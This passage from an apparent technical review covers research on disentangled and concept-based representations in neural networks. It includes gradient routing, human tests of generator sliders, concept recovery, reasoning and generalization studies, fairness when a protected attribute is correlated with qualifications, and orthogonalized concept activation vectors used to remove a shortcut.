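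Overlap is a problem for gradient routing, as it was for separating biological from technical features of DNA. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is also ordinary biology. Deleting the reserved region harms legitimate uses if this knowledge is stored there, but leaves some of the dangerous ability intact if the knowledge is stored elsewhere. They argue only that routing may offer a better compromise than filtering.

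The two approaches can also be combined. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid with two kinds of target, one of which they wanted it to avoid. The agent had two experts, and gradient routing assigned one to each kind of target. When labels were scarce, using only the expert for the wanted kind gave better results than ordinary training or filtering, and it worked to some extent even with labels for 1% of the targets. The experts' roles were known from the start, so nobody had to interpret them afterwards. However, the method works only if the remaining expert behaves sensibly alone, which Cloud and colleagues say can't be assumed in more complicated settings.

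## Evidence on what built-in separation achieves

Most of the experiments so far measured how well the models separated factors. People want separated representations for purposes such as understanding a network, applying it to unfamiliar data, making its predictions fair, or editing one concept without disturbing the others. Fewer experiments test these benefits, and many of those compare models that also differ in other ways, such as the number of labels used in training.

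### Can people tell what each axis does?

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people an image generator with one slider for each latent variable. Participants moved the sliders until the generated picture matched a target, and could skip a picture after 30 seconds. The idea was that people who understand what each slider does should succeed more often.

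The researchers used dSprites and a set of curves, each made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three generators: a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and one whose sliders controlled the five true factors directly.

| Generator | DCI score, dSprites | Solved, dSprites | DCI score, curves | Solved, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |
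| VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

People did much better with the true-factor generator than with the autoencoder, but the researchers built that generator from the known factors, so the result shows how much perfect separation would help rather than what training achieves. The VAE's results fell between the two, and its differences from them were only marginally significant.

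In a separate interview, one participant noticed that two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, and found this confusing.

The next test used handwritten digits and generators with five latents. Participants matched 38% of the targets with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with β-TCVAE. They matched 73% with a version of β-TCVAE trained with digit labels to keep the digit's identity in a separate latent. Nine out of ten students interviewed found this model the easiest to understand, although none claimed to understand it completely.

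However, the generators did not reconstruct digits equally well. The autoencoder had an error of 15.5, the model with labels 20.8 and β-TCVAE 25.4. A generator that can draw fewer pictures leaves people less to search through, so they may find the target more easily by luck. Ross and colleagues reply that the model with labels could draw more than β-TCVAE and still did better. This is good evidence that the labels helped, but it doesn't explain why β-TCVAE did better than the autoencoder.

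The researchers also excluded anyone who matched none of the seven digits, which probably made the gap look smaller than it was. With ten latents, the exclusion left 42% of the people who had used the autoencoder and 88% of those who had used the model with labels.

The results also depend on the type of test. In another version, participants looked at example pictures and guessed whether one latent was low, medium or high. On the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. Interviews suggested that people were matching pictures without working out what the latent meant. None of these tests asked people to explain or correct a classifier's decisions, which many users of interpretable networks want to do.

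### Which concepts each method recovers

In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) compared how accurately concept bottlenecks, VAEs trained on pairs of images, and CME recover named concepts. CME is a post-hoc method that trains small classifiers on an existing network's activations. They used reduced versions of dSprites (36,864 images) and Shapes3D (14,000 images).

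The bottlenecks and the VAEs both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images to predict concepts with an average accuracy above 60%. The bottlenecks used labels more efficiently, probably because they train directly on concept accuracy. In the earlier study by Locatello and colleagues, a hundred labels were enough to choose a good VAE, but choosing a model takes less information than learning to predict every factor's exact value.

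CME used only 500 labelled images, about 1% of the available labels, but its accuracy on the concepts depended on the network's original task. On dSprites, Kazhdan and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: identifying the shape, detecting whether it was a heart, and detecting whether it was either a heart or large, but not both. CME predicted the task labels well for all three, but its accuracy on the concepts fell as the task depended less on their exact values.

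This limits post-hoc methods, since a network doesn't have to keep information that its task doesn't need, whereas a bottleneck does. But the bottlenecks in this comparison had labels for every image, so their higher concept accuracy doesn't show that they would be more accurate if both methods had the same number of labels. Kazhdan and colleagues present that accuracy as an upper bound.

The VAEs had a different weakness. They learned "loud" concepts, those that change many pixels, before quieter ones. In two versions of dSprites, the shape could be in four positions along each axis, widely spaced in one version and adjacent in the other. The VAEs were much worse at learning shape, size and rotation when the positions were widely spaced, while the bottlenecks were much less affected. The capacity experiment by Burgess and colleagues suggests that the VAEs struggled because a VAE with limited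 capacity encodes whatever reduces pixel error most.

### Learning to reason from fewer examples

Separated factors might also make later tasks easier to learn. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) tested this with puzzles like those in some IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. One to three factors, such as size or colour, stay the same within each row, and the solver has to pick which of six candidate images completes the last row.

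"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" reports an experiment with 360 unsupervised VAEs trained on dSprites and Shapes3D. The VAEs were frozen, and ten reasoning networks were trained on each one's representation. Early in training, networks that used more disentangled representations solved more puzzles. The FactorVAE score predicted this accuracy well, the DCI score slightly less well, and the mutual information gap only weakly. Having each latent encode only one factor seems to matter more than having each factor occupy only one latent.

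The advantage was clearest in the first 20,000 training steps. By 100,000 steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error was a much better predictor of accuracy. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps used 640,000 puzzles. The paper calls this the few-sample regime, but most practical tasks have fewer labelled examples than that.

Locatello and colleagues repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with VAEs trained on pairs of images, and again the benefit appeared only with few samples. As in their other tests, the VAEs with lower training loss did better, so a user could choose a good one by its training loss, without factor labels.

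These are correlations across models, so something else could explain them. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue that reasoning of this kind doesn't need a separate latent for each factor. They found that informativeness, or how much a representation reveals about the factors, predicts performance better than disentanglement does. More disentangled models also tend to be more informative, which they think explains the earlier results.

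van Steenkiste and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They checked that most of their VAEs reconstructed images well, and found that early accuracy depended much more on disentanglement than on reconstruction error. But reconstruction error is a rough measure of informativeness. A VAE can redraw nearly every pixel correctly and still lose a factor that changes only a few, so Nai and colleagues' explanation seems the more likely one.

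### Unfamiliar combinations of familiar factors

A network that represents colour and shape separately should, in theory, recognize a pink elephant after seeing only grey elephants and pink flamingos. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) made this argument for VAEs and tested it by leaving some combinations of factors out of training. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed combinations such as thick 7s or narrow 0s from a set of handwritten digits. The retrained model could still reconstruct digits with the missing stroke and character widths.

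Later studies by Montero and colleagues (2021) and Xu and colleagues, which compared VAEs with different degrees of disentanglement, were less encouraging. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), both found that more disentangled VAEs did no better on new combinations of factors, or even did worse. Montero and colleagues chose the held-out combinations by hand and Xu and colleagues chose them at random, so the result doesn't depend on one way of dividing the data. Both studies used only VAEs in which each latent is a single number.

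*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested classifiers on new combinations of shape and size in dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D. Accuracy was generally low and often no better than guessing. The same models accurately classified a random sample of unseen images, so the new combinations caused the failure.

A linear classifier did even worse than a small neural network, which suggests that the problem was in the encoder. If the encoder had put shape in its own latents whatever the object's size, even a simple classifier should have been able to use them. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about new colours. Its encoders often failed on a cube whose colour, such as yellow, was not close enough to any in the training data, and the decoder produced a familiar colour instead. This happened however disentangled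 the encoder was on familiar data.

Träuble and colleagues found that VAEs could reconstruct large objects from viewing angles at which they had never seen large objects. An encoder may be able to extend a pattern across size and angle because both vary smoothly, unlike shape, which takes a few unrelated values.

The relationship between disentanglement and combinatorial generalization was still an open question in August 2026. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls it unclear and identifies interacting factors as the hard case. In dSprites, for example, a 90-degree rotation leaves a square unchanged but changes many pixels in the image of a heart. A model can encode shape and rotation in separate latents and still fail to predict how a particular shape looks when rotated.

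Separation has not clearly improved predictions on new real data either. In the DNA study, the biological features were about as good as an ordinary network's features for recognizing enhancers from an independent project.

### Fairness when factors are correlated

Two 2019 papers, one by Locatello et al. and one by Creager et al., studied disentanglement as a route to fairer predictions. If a person's sex has its own latent variable, a user can leave that variable out and train a classifier on the rest.

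Dropping the latent that encodes a protected attribute works well when the attribute is independent of everything else. Suppose a representation encodes a skill score q and an independent protected attribute s, both with variance one. If each has its own latent, dropping the one for s leaves a latent that contains no information about s. If the latents are instead the mixtures (q + s)/√2 and (q − s)/√2, the one that remains after dropping the other still has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with s.

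Separation works less well for fairness when the sensitive attribute is correlated with a qualification. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women in a dataset have the certificate that a job requires. A classifier that uses only the certificate latent will accept men and women at those rates, even if the representation is perfectly disentangled. This is fair if fairness means treating people with the same qualification alike, but not if it means accepting men and women at equal rates, and separation can't satisfy both standards here.

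Träuble and colleagues found that correlation also makes the factors harder to separate. The loudness effect could make this worse, because a VAE may use its limited capacity on a conspicuous property such as colour. Unsupervised separation is therefore least reliable when a protected attribute is correlated with relevant qualifications, which is also when people are most likely to need it.

### Making CAVs perpendicular after training

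Editing requires that changing one axis changes only one concept. The diagonal sliders in the VAE fail this test, and so do ordinary CAVs, as when the "necktie" direction also added a mustache. Erogullari and colleagues try to correct the CAVs without retraining the network. They collect the CAVs as the rows of a matrix C, scale each to length one, and minimise

L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the layer's activations from the concept labels, which keeps each CAV pointing towards its concept. The second sums the squared cosine similarities between different CAVs, so it is zero when they are all perpendicular. Two CAVs with a cosine similarity of 0.44, like "necktie" and "beard" in the earlier invented example, contribute 2 × 0.44² ≈ 0.39. A user can also give more weight to chosen pairs of concepts.

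The number α controls the trade-off between making the CAVs perpendicular and keeping them accurate at detecting their concepts. The AUC of the readings along the CAVs measures this accuracy. For one image network on CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 made the CAVs perpendicular and slightly raised the average AUC. At much higher values the AUC dropped sharply, because the penalty outweighed the term that ties each direction to its concept.

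Results for individual concepts differ from the average. In one run, AUC rose most for "Pale Skin" and fell most for "Young". The method needs many more units than concepts, because a layer has only as many perpendicular directions as units.

The strongest evidence comes from removing a shortcut. Erogullari and colleagues added a printed timestamp to 40% of the CelebA images with blond hair and 0.5% of the others, then trained a network to recognize blond hair. They also added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, which correlated the timestamp with an irrelevant concept. As intended, the network learned to rely on the timestamp, and it did poorly on a test set where every image had a timestamp.

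They then subtracted the activation along the timestamp's CAV while the network was running. With the ordinary CAV, accuracy on the timestamped images improved only slightly, and accuracy on clean images fell significantly. With the perpendicular CAV, the network did well on both sets of images.

A simplified calculation shows how removing the ordinary CAV's direction can damage other information. Suppose half the people have blond hair, and the layer has one unit for the timestamp and one for blond hair, each either 0 or 1. The average difference between images with and without a timestamp is then about (1, 0.61), because nearly everyone with a timestamp is blond. Removing the component along this direction from a clean image of a blond person, (0, 1), leaves about (−0.44, 0.73), so the image loses 27% of its evidence for blond hair.

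The CAV for blond hair is about (0.40, 1), so its cosine with the timestamp's CAV is 0.80. If we rotate the two away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular, the timestamp's CAV becomes roughly (1, 0.09). Removing it now reduces the same image's evidence for blond hair by less than 1%. Equal rotation almost corrects both CAVs here because they were off by similar amounts in opposite directions. This may not be true of other pairs, and two perpendicular directions can both be wrong.

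The comparison between the two kinds of CAV is well controlled, because both used the same trained network and the same concept labels. Removing the direction changed the predictions, so the network was using what the direction represents. But the comparison covers only one artificial shortcut in one network, and the researchers knew exactly which images contained the shortcut. The evidence from inserting a necktie into generated faces is weaker, because it consists of a few example pictures.

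### Separation before and after training compared

Erogullari and colleagues compared their CAVs only with ordinary CAVs, not with a network trained to separate concepts. Leemann and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They trained four kinds of VAE on versions of Shapes3D in which two factors were correlated, then searched each VAE's latent space for better directions without labels. One search used ICA, and another used their disjoint-mechanisms rule, under which directions should respond to separate parts of the image.

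The table gives DCI scores averaged over three choices of correlated factors, with five random seeds for each.

| VAE | Its own axes | After ICA | After the disjoint-mechanisms search |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| FactorVAE | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The disjoint-mechanisms search improved on the VAE's own axes in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and correlated factors. FactorVAE's average still fell because its score in the remaining case dropped from 0.71 to 0.56. ICA usually did no better than the original axes, as expected when the factors are dependent.

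This comparison controls for information better than the reasoning studies do. The search only changes the axes used to read the latent space, so both versions contain the same information about the image, and neither used factor labels. The search does take extra computing time. The VAEs had also already trained with penalties meant to separate the factors, so the experiment shows that a post-hoc search can improve built-in separation but doesn't show that the search can replace it.

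Leemann and colleagues also tried an ordinary classifier with a six-unit layer and no such penalty. With uncorrelated factors, the layer's own axes had a DCI score of 0.29, and ICA raised it to 0.65. Training to classify had pulled the activations into clusters, which are far from Gaussian and therefore suit ICA. When two factors were strongly correlated, the best method reached only 0.39 to 0.44. A post-hoc method can separate independent factors in an ordinary network fairly well, but it too has difficulty with correlated ones. The DCI score doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the directions the method found.

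Concept whitening usually detected its concepts better than CAVs did, but the CAVs in that test used a different kind of negative example. A better comparison would use the same labelled images and starting network for concept whitening and perpendicular CAVs, then measure accuracy and the side effects of removing each concept.

The two approaches would probably differ less in labelling effort than their descriptions suggest. Erogullari and colleagues used labels for 42 concepts on the CelebA images, including the timestamp and the box, while concept whitening needs only a separate set of examples for each concept. They also suggest adding their orthogonality loss to the network's training, which would make their approach a training-time method.
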